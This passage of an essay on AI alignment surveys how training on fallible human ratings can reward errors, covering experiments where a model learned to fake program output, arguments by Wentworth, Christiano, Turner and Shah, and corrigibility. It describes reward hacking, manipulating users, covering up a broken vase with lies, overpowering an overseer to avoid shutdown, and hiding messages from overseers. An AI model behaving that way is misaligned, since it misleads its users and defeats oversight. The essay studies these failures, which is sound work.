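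Suppose a reviewer approves 20% of bad household plans at random and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Good plans receive an average reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.2, so training favours good plans about 70% as strongly as it would if the reviewer made no mistakes.

The false passes could instead follow a pattern, with both rates unchanged. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of bad plan. The reviewer always catches four and always passes the fifth, in which the assistant describes a payment as an old subscription and then stops it. His false pass rate is still 20%, but this kind of bad plan earns 1.0, more than the good plans. As training shifts the assistant towards it, the false pass rate climbs towards 100%, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

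Hiring more reviewers helps only if their mistakes are independent. With 100 such reviewers, a bad plan's average score will nearly always be between 0.1 and 0.3, far below a good plan's 0.9. If every reviewer shares the blind spot, the fifth kind of plan will average 1.0 however many the company hires.

Even a slight shared bias can have a large effect once training acts on it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions may push many raters in the same direction, perhaps towards responses that offer immediate emotional validation. In one of its illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of preferring a certain response by 15 percentage points. Across all the labels, that response is then preferred 53% of the time when it should be preferred 50% of the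 time. A reward model that fits this figure gives the favoured response a reward about 0.12 higher than its rival's. Under the usual formula for RLHF with a drift penalty, this multiplies the response's odds against its rival by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when the strength of selection, 1/λ, is 10 and about 37 when it is 30. The numbers are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to have found the bias in any real model.

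Egashira and colleagues compared the effects of random and patterned errors. They added both kinds to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and used it to train two small language models. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Patterned rejections of right answers had the same effect. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and kept improving.

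False passes that followed a pattern were worse. With a checker that accepted near misses, the false pass rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned full marks, so the model had little to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off lower than it otherwise would have. In other runs the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic. Its accuracy fell almost to zero when the word was "python", because it learned to write something that looked like a program and then invent the program's output. For the sum above, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637.

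The false pass rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, and performance could collapse even when that rate was very low. One pattern of false passes led to collapse when it was lopsided around the right answer, while a symmetrical version with more errors only limited the model's performance. The outcome also depended on whether the model could exploit the pattern. *Checking the Checkers* calls a patterned false pass exploitable when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues found that a practically unexploitable one only caused a delay.

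The experiments used small models and planted errors, so they don't establish how common such patterns are among human raters. They do support the claim that the result can arise without anyone intending it. A model can learn to write fake program output without having any concept of a checker.

### Slightly wrong and far wrong

None of this shows that the harm is large. Tyre and Wentworth's dialogue starts from Yudkowsky's claim that people's errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", and that a system which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. Tyre asks why the result would be lethal, since a reward model that is slightly wrong should lose only a little value where it is wrong.

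John Wentworth agrees that a small error is harmless if it is small everywhere. For example, suppose the owner's estimate of what each plan is worth to the family is always within £5 a month of its true value. The plan he rates highest can then be at most £10 a month worse than the best one, because he has overrated it by at most £5 and underrated the best plan by at most £5. Searching through more plans doesn't change that limit.

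Suppose instead that he is exactly right about 9,999 plans and overrates one by £300 a month. His average error is only 3p. But if that plan really costs the family £200 a month, he rates it as a gain of £100. It then ranks above the best correctly rated plan, which would gain them £60 a month, and choosing it leaves them £260 a month worse off than that plan would have. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Wentworth thinks human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want in many situations.

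One of his mild, everyday examples is a theme park. Queues may take up 95% of a day there but only 30% of the memory of it, so a park designed for the ratings people give afterwards would be tedious to visit. In his lethal examples, a system learns to aim at the rating process and then acquires far more power than it had in training. It might stage whatever the raters' cameras can see and neglect everything else, or lock the raters into suits that make them press the thumbs-up button.

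Tyre objects that trainers would test for such behaviour in simulation and penalise it heavily. Wentworth replies that a system that cares about real ratings would leave the simulated people alone, because the real raters are outside the simulation and can mark it down. The same concern for ratings would lead it to use the suits once it could reach the real raters. This scenario goes well beyond the restaurant and the timing bug, because it assumes a system that plans towards a learned goal and understands how its trainers work. Selection on fallible labels doesn't by itself guarantee either.

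Selecting for high ratings doesn't always favour large errors over true value, either. A commenter under the dialogue cited theorems he proved with Drake Thomas, in which a rating is the sum of true value and an independent error. If extremely high true values are sufficiently more common than extremely large errors, selecting harder for the rating keeps increasing true value. Another commenter objected that the error isn't independent of true value, because it tends to be largest where the rating peaks. The first commenter accepted that independence was probably the weakest part of the argument.

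### What honesty would need in order to win

The most direct reply is that training may never reach the optimum that Theorem 5.1 describes. Developers limit how far a model can drift from its starting point, and they stop training long before it has found every way to raise its score. If the engineer's predictable mistakes made up 0.1% of the labels instead of 4%, a model would gain little from learning them and might finish training without doing so. But this defence works only if the model learns the task well before it learns the mistakes, which didn't happen in Egashira and colleagues' near-miss runs. Developers would also have to know when to stop, which is difficult when their only measure of success contains the same mistakes.

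Others expect training to produce an honest system because honesty is simpler. An honest system only has to report what it believes, while one that simulates the evaluator also has to predict what the evaluator gets wrong. Wentworth allows that simplicity could determine which one training produces if the raters knew everything, as in Theorem 5.2, since both would then score the same. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, however, the honest system scores lower, and it has to be simpler by enough to make up the difference. If the mistakes are numerous and irregular, predicting them makes the simulator much more complex. But some mistakes add only a very short exception to an honest rule, such as "call it correct if the only fault is in the timing". If Yudkowsky is right that people's errors are easy to describe, simplicity gives the least protection against the most important errors.

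Tyre's version of this reply depends on the order of learning. Early in training, a system has no clear idea of how it is rated, so it learns simple aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people. These might survive after it comes to understand the rating process. Tyre acknowledges that the system would have to generalise by the right amount. From penalties for stabbing, shooting and freezing people, it has to conclude that violating anyone's bodily autonomy is bad, or it will harm people in a way that wasn't penalised. But it must not generalise further and conclude that the common feature of the penalised actions is a low rating. Wentworth doubts that early aversions would have much influence on a very general intelligence, which he expects to work mainly by modelling the world and planning. Tyre answers that GPT-4, then the leading model, was already quite general and seemed closer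 to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

The reply that best fits current language models is that they start from human text, which contains a great deal about honesty, so they might already be strongly inclined to tell the truth. The penalised-RLHF formula gives an estimate of how strong that inclination would have to be. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the model will call a timing bug a bug, and that the engineer's verdict gives a reward of 1 to the false answer and 0 to the true one. The formula multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(1/λ), so the false answer becomes more likely than the true one once 1/λ exceeds 6.9. Starting odds of a million to one raise that threshold only to 13.8.

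The formula is too pessimistic in two ways. At odds of 1,000 to 1 against the false answer, a model that writes eight answers to each question would give the false one for only about one timing bug in 125, so training would seldom reinforce it. The formula also treats every question separately, whereas what a real network learns from one question affects its answers to others. Honest answers to the 950 pieces of code that the engineer judges correctly may strengthen honesty on the 40 that she doesn't. The reply succeeds only if this effect is stronger than that of the rewards on those 40.

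A model that knows what people want may still not act on it. For example, an assistant that can explain why families need insurance may still sort the Sunday list by savings. Dragan attributes this gap to training. Developers train the model on people's feedback, not on what it knows about their wishes, and people approved the restaurant hack in their feedback.

She thinks it is promising to ask the model directly what people would object to and use its answers as the target. When she gave her talk in 2024, those answers weren't stable enough. She had asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It said yes when she asked for only a yes or no, but no when she also asked for an explanation.

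A third commenter under the dialogue suggested that the two sides have different systems in mind. He found the optimistic arguments convincing for a model that mostly imitates people and then gets some feedback on individual actions, but not for a system that discovers a lot of useful new information for itself and builds on it. If he is right, the protection that comes from human text should weaken as developers rely less on imitation and more on reward.

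## The view that the fault lies in making approval the goal

When Christiano said that sensible developers wouldn't build systems that maximise an explicit goal, he already had an alternative in mind. His *approval-directed agent* takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest. A household assistant of this kind would sort the Sunday list by what it expects the owner to think of each item, rather than by pounds saved. Critics reply that this replaces a badly specified goal with something worse, a system whose only aim is someone's approval.

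### Acting on a predicted rating

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rates few actions in practice because Arthur relies on predictions. In the simplest version, the designers have a system that can assign probabilities to English sentences. They use it to predict how good Hugh would say an action was, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. A program repeats this for every action and picks the one with the highest expected rating.

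Hugh has to choose his ratings with Arthur's uncertainty in mind. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, turning back 0.995 and a collapse 0, Arthur turns back. Under the first scale, Arthur takes a foolish risk even though Hugh has made no errors of judgement.

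An obvious drawback of the design is that, at chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. Christiano nevertheless thought Arthur could outperform Hugh. It could make billions of small decisions a second, each as good as one that Hugh had thought about in depth. The imagined Hugh could have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

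In return, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, whereas Arthur will help change its own design if Hugh approves. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions superficially, Arthur would work half-heartedly and somebody would soon notice. If Arthur were cleverer than Hugh expected, the only problem would be some wasted intelligence.

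Christiano recognised that Hugh might rate an action highly because he didn't understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take that action. He proposed applying the same rule to the agent's internal decisions. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, not because it led to a high rating. Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for gaps in his own understanding, so Arthur wouldn't conduct one.

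Arthur can't do this at every level, because predicting Hugh's opinion before each tiny operation would itself take more tiny operations. At some level Arthur must follow instructions or rules of thumb that somebody wrote or training produced. Training on fallible labels can produce rules that exploit those labels, so the remedy is only as good as the process that supplies the lowest level.

### When the user is inside the formula

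Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that any system that must interact with its users to achieve its goals has, by default, an incentive to optimise those users along with everything else. For instance, a system that carries out instructions will forecast more success in futures where users give it easier instructions.

*User maximization* states this view as a rule for designers. If they tell a system to maximise X, and X includes an interaction with the user, they have told it to optimise the user. The paper's example is a system that maximises the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. The rule depends on whether those instructions are a constant outside the formula or a variable inside it.

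Suppose the owner asks for a 20% cut in his bills. The assistant has a 30% chance of achieving that and a 95% chance of achieving a 5% cut. If it sends him a gloomy forecast, there is an even chance that he will settle for 5%. If the formula measures success against whatever request he ends up with, sending the forecast raises the assistant's chance of success from 30% to 62.5%. If the formula keeps the original request fixed, sending the forecast gains the assistant nothing, because a 5% cut doesn't count as success.

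Under Christiano's rule, an AI called Arthur mostly can't raise an action's rating by changing Hugh, its overseer. The rating depends on what Hugh would say on considering the action, not on what he will say after the action has changed him. A plan to wear Hugh down until he agrees to everything should get a poor rating, because the Hugh who rates it hasn't yet been worn down. If a designer instead uses the rating that the real user enters afterwards, the system can raise that rating by changing the user.

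But a judge may be wrong even if nobody can influence him. When the owner reads "stop £31 a month to this company" and wrongly thinks of an old subscription, the assistant has not pressured him into the mistake. An agent that looks for the highest predicted rating can benefit from that mistake just by predicting it.

### The actor and the grader

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, developed this into a general argument against such designs in 2022. He describes them as having two parts, an *actor* that proposes plans and a *grader* that evaluates them. In his example, designers want an AI to make diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, and try to make the actor aim to find plans that the grader scores highly. Turner calls this *grader optimisation*.

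If the designers succeed completely, the actor will aim for high scores. A plan that makes a thousand diamonds will get a high score, but a plan that makes none and leads the grader to return an enormous number will get a higher one. So the actor gains from every *adversarial input*, a plan that the grader badly overrates because of a flaw in how it evaluates plans.

Turner's claim doesn't require the actor to tamper with anything or the grader to physically exist. The grade could be whatever Albert Einstein would say about a plan after thinking about it for a while. Turner doesn't object to using grades during training, since a system that earned good grades for finding diamonds may come to care about diamonds. After some readers were confused, he added that he meant only systems that optimise only or mainly for the grader's output. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother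 and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't a grader optimiser.

With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 plans, and the grader mustn't seriously overrate any of them. Even when errors are small and random, choosing the highest-rated plan tends to select one that has been overrated, an effect known as the *optimiser's curse*. Suppose that all the owner's plans are equally good, and that his estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £10 a month. If he picks the best-looking of three plans, he will overrate it by about £8 on average. With a thousand plans the figure is £32, and with a million it is £49.

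Those errors stay fairly small, and Turner accepts that people who choose among a few options can tolerate the curse. Like Wentworth, he worries about the rare enormous errors, which an actor that searches every option will also find.

He concedes that approval-directed agents are a milder case, because they compare single actions instead of long plans. He expects little trouble from adversarial inputs if the only choices are left and right, but he does expect trouble if an action can be something like a three-paragraph description in English. A 150-word text in which each word has one acceptable alternative has more than 10^45 versions, and the agent searches for the one that would most impress its overseer.

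Simple goals don't seem to help. If the complexity of human values were the only obstacle, it should be much easier to build a safe grader for planting flowers or petting dogs. Turner thinks a superintelligent actor would exploit those graders too, because the flaw is in their judgement rather than in the definition of a flower. He takes this as a sign that something is wrong with making a grader's approval the goal.

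Turner objects that the design's parts work against each other, because the actor is trying to fool the grader while the grader is trying not to be fooled. He compares this to building a toaster with one element that heats the bread and a tiny refrigerator that cools it down. He argues that the common hope that checking a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the inventor knows how the checker works and designs plans to mislead it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat cleverer. These were personal estimates with no experiment behind them.

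Graders that leave nothing to exploit are an exception. One reader described a grader that gives full marks to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and zero to everything else. Turner agreed that an actor couldn't fool it. But the designers of such a grader must already know the plan they want, and people mostly want capable AI for plans they couldn't have written themselves.

### The child who cares about the verdict

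Turner explains his alternative with the example of a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can make him care about whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about actually working hard and behaving well. As long as she understands more than he does, he will behave almost the same either way.

The two boys start to behave differently as they become more intelligent. The boy who cares about her evaluations notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans involving the teacher slightly too highly, so he spends a little less time on his homework and a little more near the gym. Once he is much more intelligent, he studies his model of her in detail and perhaps finds that a meaningless pattern on a blackboard makes it return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The other boy has no reason to draw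 the pattern, because drawing it isn't hard work.

Turner argues that the two versions differ in more than how closely they copy what the mother wants. He compares two people obsessed with diamonds, one of whom prefers pink ones and the other white. He would expect both to make diamonds however intelligent they became, but he wouldn't expect that of an AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds.

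The boy who cares about hard work can still misjudge a plan. In an example another reader sent to Turner, he learns about neurosurgery and asks a friend to operate on his brain so that he won't get distracted in class. Turner accepted that this could happen, but argued that the boy would regard it as a mistake and try to avoid such mistakes, since a plan that only seems to make him hard-working gets him nothing he values. The boy who cares about his mother's verdicts would instead count a plan as a success even if she approved of it by mistake.

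A household assistant whose goal is the family's security might cancel the insurance because it misread the bank statement. Once it learned what the payment was for, it would restore the policy, whether or not the owner had noticed. An assistant whose goal is the owner's approval would have no reason to restore the policy if the owner hadn't noticed, and would have some reason to look for similar payments to cancel.

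### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the argument important but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build such systems. He argued that a useful AI's plans must have gone through very strong selection, whatever goes on inside it, and that nearly every proposal relies on people for information about what to select. If that information gets slightly distorted, the plans will be strongly selected for something slightly wrong. The distortion shows up in a grader optimiser as a grader that the actor can fool, and in Turner's alternative as values that aren't quite the ones the designers intended.

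Turner's parable assumes that the mother gets a son with the right values. Shah asked why she wouldn't instead get a son who valued challenging work, and so took harder and harder courses and got worse and worse grades. Training an AI to value diamonds could go wrong in the same way. A trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds in front of the camera for real ones, reward the plan that put it there, and so produce a system that cares about pictures. She might also reward the thought of making "pretty, transparent rocks", and the system might eventually fill the universe with quartz.

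Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made much the same objection. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI will seem to the programmer to be looking for loopholes, even though by its own definition it has found a clever way to make diamonds. The conflict seems to have gone away only because the programmer's view has been left out.

Shah was also unimpressed by the observation that people compare two or three plans instead of every possible one, because those few plans don't arise at random and one has to ask what produced them and what it was selecting for. Another commenter pointed out that planning is likely to be useful, so developers will need safe ways to do it. Turner replied that he objected to giving a planner the aim of high evaluations, not to planning itself.

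How a system finds its plans matters, though. One reader imagined getting a 600-token essay praising a company from GPT-3, an older language model. The reader expected ordinary sampling to produce a reasonable essay, but a search for the highest-scoring text to produce something like the word "good" repeated. RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the original model lies between these extremes.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, offered people as a counterexample. They presumably have values of their own and don't look for ways to deceive themselves, but they regularly talk themselves into cults and strange ideologies. A system that thought as much as a whole society might do so at least as often. Turner said this had raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but he still saw a great difference between a mind that tries to avoid them and one that benefits from them.

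He replied to Shah that an agent doesn't need perfect values. People love their mothers for a lifetime without having an exactly correct version of that love. A strange value that took over someone's decisions only when she saw a particular QR code might do little harm. But a single plan can ruin a grader optimiser if its grader badly overrates that plan, because the optimiser is searching for exactly such a plan.

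Shah answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit the remaining errors. A grader could also see far more than the finished plan. Nobody can judge an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, but the reasoning behind it might reveal what the DNA was for. Among imperfect values, he was worried about one aimed at pictures of diamonds, which the agent would pursue with all of its intelligence, and not about ones that rarely become active.

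### Where the exchange ended

Turner and Shah didn't settle the matter, partly because of a short program in which Turner had sketched an agent that values diamonds. The agent repeatedly modifies its plan and keeps the changes that raise its own estimate of how many diamonds the plan will produce. Shah couldn't see why this didn't count as optimising the output of a grader. He accepted that the agent might behave differently from a system that cared about the estimate itself, since such a system might look for ways to trick the estimator, while Turner's agent would reject that plan because it would produce no diamonds.

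That difference is real, but it protects less than it may seem to. If a modification raises the estimate because the estimator has made a mistake, Turner's agent will keep that modification. Like the assistant that sorts approved plans by savings, it can rank errors highest without looking for them.

The longest discussion was between Shah and Charles Foster, who had commented on drafts of Turner's essays. Foster argued that grader optimisation requires designers both to get the actor to care about the grader's verdict and to build a grader that the actor can't exploit. With an agent that values diamonds directly, he said, they only have to get it to care about diamonds, because it can then use its own intelligence to avoid being fooled.

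Shah thought that instilling the right values and building a reliable grader were hard for the same reason, which is that it is difficult to judge accurately what an AI proposes. Trainers who can't tell real diamonds from a picture will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values, while trainers who can tell have most of what they need for a reliable grader. He allowed that solving 80% of the problem might be enough to instil values, whereas a grader would need more than 99%. This concession matters a good deal because people's judgement will surely remain imperfect.

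Foster replied that it would be enough to understand why the AI had chosen a plan, even if the plan itself was too complicated to assess. Shah accepted that as accurate judgement. By the end, Foster agreed that it wasn't obvious which design was better, though he still thought an agent with its own values was more promising on balance. He pointed out that a grader optimiser would need somebody to restrain it for as long as it ran. If forced to choose for certain tasks, Shah preferred the grader optimiser, because people often don't know what they want. They may want an AI to help them work it out, and they can't instil a value they haven't yet identified.

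Turner's argument shows that making approval the goal adds a source of harm, because the system then benefits from errors in the verdict and a more capable system can find more of them. But the danger may remain without that goal. The company might train its assistant to care about the family, but if it rewarded the cancelled insurance during training, the assistant may have learnt that caring for a family includes stopping payments nobody recognises. It would then repeat that error without looking for other harms the owner would miss. How much safer this is depends on how many such errors the training rewarded, which neither Turner nor Shah tried to measure.

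### Judging by the person as he is now

In March 2026, Byrnes returned to Christiano's idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, a family of methods Christiano proposed for building approval-directed agents. Byrnes never believed these methods would work very well, but he thought the idea of an approval-directed agent might be worth saving.

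He starts from a comparison by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. If an agent aims to maximise its score from a function that rates outcomes, it may rewrite the function to give higher scores. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge each plan with the current function, under which the rewrite gains nothing. Similarly, an agent that aims to maximise a person's future rating of its actions may deceive or brainwash him. If it judges each plan by what the person thinks now, the plan to brainwash him scores low, because he would be appalled by it.

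Byrnes describes a case where he thinks something like this already happens. A man called Alex takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he may be sure he could get it by a trick. But while he is still considering the trick, before Hugh can be deceived, he imagines what Hugh would think of it and feels ashamed. Byrnes attributes this shame to an innate human drive he calls Approval Reward, which he presents as a hypothesis about the brain.

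If he is right, a mind can care a great deal about someone's approval and still not want to get it by deception. Turner's two boys leave out this possibility. The boy who cares about verdicts searches his model of his mother for weaknesses, whereas Alex uses his model of Hugh to decide whether such a search would be acceptable. (Alex might go ahead with the trick anyway, as Byrnes admits, if other motives were strong enough.)

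Byrnes leaves two of Demski's problems open. No company could hire enough people to inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a working system would consider, so the system needs a learnt substitute for the human overseer, which may be wrong. The overseer may also know too little. An AI inventing a new technology will have ideas that its overseer can't understand, and an imitation of the overseer won't understand them either.

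These problems resemble the household one. The substitute owner inside the assistant would reject a plan to deceive the real owner. But if it were shown the £31 payment by name and amount, it would probably mistake the payment for an old subscription, just as he does. Using the present owner as judge therefore protects better against attempts to change his mind than against the mistakes he already makes. Christiano also hopes that overseers would object to any action that took advantage of such mistakes, which is part of the view that a helpful system would avoid such actions.

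A commenter asked Byrnes what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what was actually good. The commenter thought that people mostly seek the approval of other living people. Byrnes replied that he only needed the mechanism to exist in some people, who act on their image of themselves even when confident that nobody will find out. He was trying to understand how the mechanism works, and wrote that he had no plan for building it into an AI.

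### Designers who know that users misjudge

When Christiano proposed his design, he knew that Hugh would sometimes approve of actions Hugh didn't understand, but Christiano regarded this as a flaw and tried to remove it. A company that has measured its users' mistakes and kept approval as its target is harder to excuse. Suppose the firm behind the household assistant contacts the owners of 1,000 cancelled payments and explains what each payment was for, and thirty want the payment restored. The firm then tries a version of the Sunday list that states what every payment buys, and the figure falls to ten. But owners also approve a fifth fewer cancellations and rate the new version lower. The firm keeps the old list and goes on tuning the assistant for approval.

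It may be that nobody at the firm wants any family to lose its insurance. The firm would have been just as pleased if those 30 owners had been better informed and had approved anyway. But it has deliberately chosen a target that rewards the errors, even though it has an estimate of how many there are and a way to prevent two thirds of them. It has accepted the harm as a side effect for the sake of the ratings.

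A firm that takes a cut of each saving may go further. If it tests descriptions such as "unused legacy subscription" and keeps the ones that produce the fewest questions, it depends on owners not understanding. One way to tell the two firms apart is to ask whether each would add a clear explanation if doing so were free and didn't lower its ratings. The firm that merely tolerates the errors would, but the firm that profits from them wouldn't, because an owner who understood the payment wouldn't cancel it.

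Turner's distinction between training with grades and aiming at grades applies to both firms. A company that trains a product on its users' ratings decides what training will reward. That doesn't settle whether the product will aim at high ratings, and the company may not know whether it does. Someone who builds Christiano's rule into the program decides both the reward and the aim, because the code instructs the program to take the action with the highest expected rating.

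## The view that a helpful system would stay clear of the errors

Christiano expected an agent built on his rule to avoid exploiting its overseer's blind spots, without anyone having to list them. The agent he describes in *Corrigibility* serves its user's short-term preferences, which cover much more than the current task. The owner wants lower bills, but he also wants to know what the assistant has cancelled and wants it to stop when he tells it to. An agent that gives proper weight to all these preferences turns off when he presses the button because he wants it to, so it needs no special mechanism to make it accept correction.

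### Predicting the objection

Such an agent could still be mistaken about a person's preferences, but Christiano argues that the most important predictions are easy. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of a person to predict that he doesn't want to be lied to. And if the agent is considering an action precisely because it would manipulate him or stop him from correcting the agent, it shouldn't be hard to predict that he would object.

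If the assistant favours describing the £31 payment as an "unused legacy subscription" because the owner tends to approve such items, it already predicts that the description will mislead him and that he will approve the item as a result. To predict that he'd be angry, it only has to include those facts when it estimates how happy he would be. It doesn't need any knowledge of insurance.

Yudkowsky had suggested that such predictions seem easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagreed. He thinks reading a description of a plan and judging whether it misleads somebody is objectively easier than inventing a deceptive plan, so a system clever enough to deceive its user should be clever enough to foresee the user's objection. Greater capability would then make failures rarer, whereas in Yudkowsky's story about the happiness AI it keeps causing new disasters. Christiano also expected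 plenty of evidence on this point long before anyone had to rely on it.

The system's prediction of how the owner would react depends heavily on what the description of the action includes. Suppose the assistant finds the insurance payment by sorting for savings, not by looking for manipulative actions. It knows what the payment buys and that the owner has forgotten. If it asks how he would feel about no longer paying £31 a month to a company with that name, it will predict that he'd be pleased, but if it asks about losing the cover on his house, it will predict that he'd be horrified. Christiano's argument works when the system includes everything relevant it knows in the question. A system that searches for the owner's mistakes is already considering the incriminating fact, but one that finds a mistake by accident may leave that fact out of the question.

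Christiano's argument mostly applies to situations like those in training, and he sets aside the problem that a learned predictor of objections may fail on unfamiliar actions. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the predictor fail and then train it on them. He grants that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures. This is a large exception, because Turner's argument about graders also applies to such a predictor.

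### Correcting small mistakes

Christiano's other reason for optimism is that a corrigible system that starts out slightly wrong should tend to improve. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own values, so a distortion in those values will persist or grow. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's values, and even if it knows those values only roughly, it knows the overseer would want that rough version improved. Many starting points therefore lead towards the same acceptable result, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad *basin of attraction*. He compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

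Suppose the assistant begins with 20 wrong beliefs about what the family wants. The owner can notice 16 of them, and each monthly review removes half of the noticeable ones that remain. After four months, one of the 16 is left, along with all four that the owner can't notice. Christiano's agent could help correct these too, because keeping its user informed is part of what he means by corrigible. If it knows what the £31 buys and can see that the owner doesn't, it should tell him. Beliefs that are wrong in ways neither of them can see would still remain. The assistant won't avoid these errors, though it won't seek them out.

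The argument doesn't extend to an agent that accepts correction only as a means to its own long-term aims. Christiano says that if those aims differ even slightly from its overseer's, the two become adversaries and corrigibility breaks down completely. He also admits that some small changes to a mind would stop it from being corrigible, and that designers would have to make such changes unlikely.

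Yudkowsky worried that a principle which looks corrigible in a weak system might produce extreme behaviour once a far more intelligent one reconsidered it. He therefore wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. Christiano hoped that people would supervise the individual steps of a system's reasoning, so that corrigibility became part of that reasoning rather than a principle the system could reconsider. He gave even odds that somebody could state in advance a clean concept of corrigibility that would matter in analysing AI systems.

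### The broken vase

In 2022 Christiano gave a different reason to think that corrigible systems are a distinct kind. He argued that a system can earn a high rating in two very different ways, and that anything in between earns a low rating. His example is an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house.

| What the AI does | How the owner rates it | How he would rate it if he knew everything |
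|---|---|---|
| Tells him about the vase | Well | Best of the four |
| Clears up the pieces and doesn't mention it | Less well | Less well |
| Puts something else in the vase's place and denies knowing about it if he asks | Worse still | Worse still |
| Buys a similar-looking vase and covers the swap with an elaborate set of lies | Best of the four | Worst of the four |

The half-hearted cover-up scores worst because the owner finds out both that he has lost a vase and that the AI tried to hide it. A cover-up beats a confession only if he notices nothing. Christiano sees the same pattern when someone tells an AI to turn itself off. The AI can comply, resist feebly and get a low rating, or overpower the person so that he can't give it a low rating.

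Suppose the owner gives 7 out of 10 for a confession, 10 for a house with nothing apparently wrong, and 0 for a lie he catches. A cover-up that succeeds with probability q then scores 10q on average. One that works 30% of the time scores 3, and the AI does better by confessing unless its cover-ups work more than 70% of the time. A training process that starts with an honest system and changes it a little at a time would have to pass through scores below 7 to reach scores above 7.

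Christiano thought the gap would make it fairly quick to train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. Most of the work would be predicting what people rate highly, which a capable system must do anyway. But he was wary of relying on the gap. One hope is to find a measure of distance between behaviours that leaves a clear buffer between the good and the bad, and to use that measure to define corrigibility. Another is that a system trained gradually will settle into corrigible behaviours and have trouble leaving them. He wrote that he didn't think either hope "works robustly".

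Others in the discussion had similar doubts. One agreed that the behaviours look separate along a single line but wasn't sure they would stay separate in many dimensions. Another said the hard part of the worst case was a narrow tunnel from one side to the other along which the rating hardly drops. The household assistant could find such a tunnel by gradually changing its monthly report. In January it announces the lapsed insurance in the first line. By March the news is in an appendix, and by May the appendix reads "policy changes completed". None of the reports contains a lie the owner could catch, but each worries him a little less than the last and earns a slightly better rating.

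Christiano replied that he couldn't write down any measure of closeness that separated the two groups, and that anyone who could would probably have solved the problem. He was pointing out that people rate the behaviours highly for different reasons, since the rater understands what happened after a confession but not after the perfect cover-up.

A third commenter doubted that a barrier in the ratings would hold, because the standard training method may work well partly by jumping over such barriers. A system might also cross without a jump if practice at fiction and negotiation made it much better at forging receipts and keeping a story straight. Its chance of getting away with a cover-up might rise from 10% to 90% before it had ever tried one, and its first attempt would then score 9 on average, against 7 for a confession. Christiano expected greater capability to help a system predict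 what people object to, but it also improves the system's cover-ups.

He suggested that researchers would usually do better to work directly on eliciting latent knowledge, because an AI that honestly tells its user what is going on has the core of what he means by corrigibility.

### What the overseer would have to know

Christiano's arguments rely on an overseer, real or predicted, whose judgement takes account of what the system knows. Providing such an overseer is the problem of *informed oversight*. Even an overseer smarter than the system may fail, because the system can have thoughts that he doesn't have. In Arbital's example, an agent solves a sudoku and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it has many solutions and most of his don't match the fragment, so he can't tell whether the fragment belongs to any solution.

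In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages but can't detect such messages. He has to give every picture the same score whether or not it contains one, so he either rewards the messages or fails to reward their absence. Christiano's own example is an agent that paints, whose work a person can't judge as original or not without knowing which other pictures the agent drew on. If the agent looked them up, the overseer can check the record, but if it memorised them in training, he would need new techniques to identify them.

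One remedy is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its decision. They would then have all the information the agent used, but only if they understood how the agent works well enough to interpret its reasoning.

Another approach is to have the agent explain itself. A commenter on the Arbital page noted that this works for the sudoku, because the agent can show the whole solution. It doesn't work for the cat picture, because a short proof can show that a picture contains a message but not that it doesn't. Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, so the difficulty is getting the agent to give the arguments against its own proposal. If the developers simply reward it for useful information, it may choose proposals because there is a lot to say about them.

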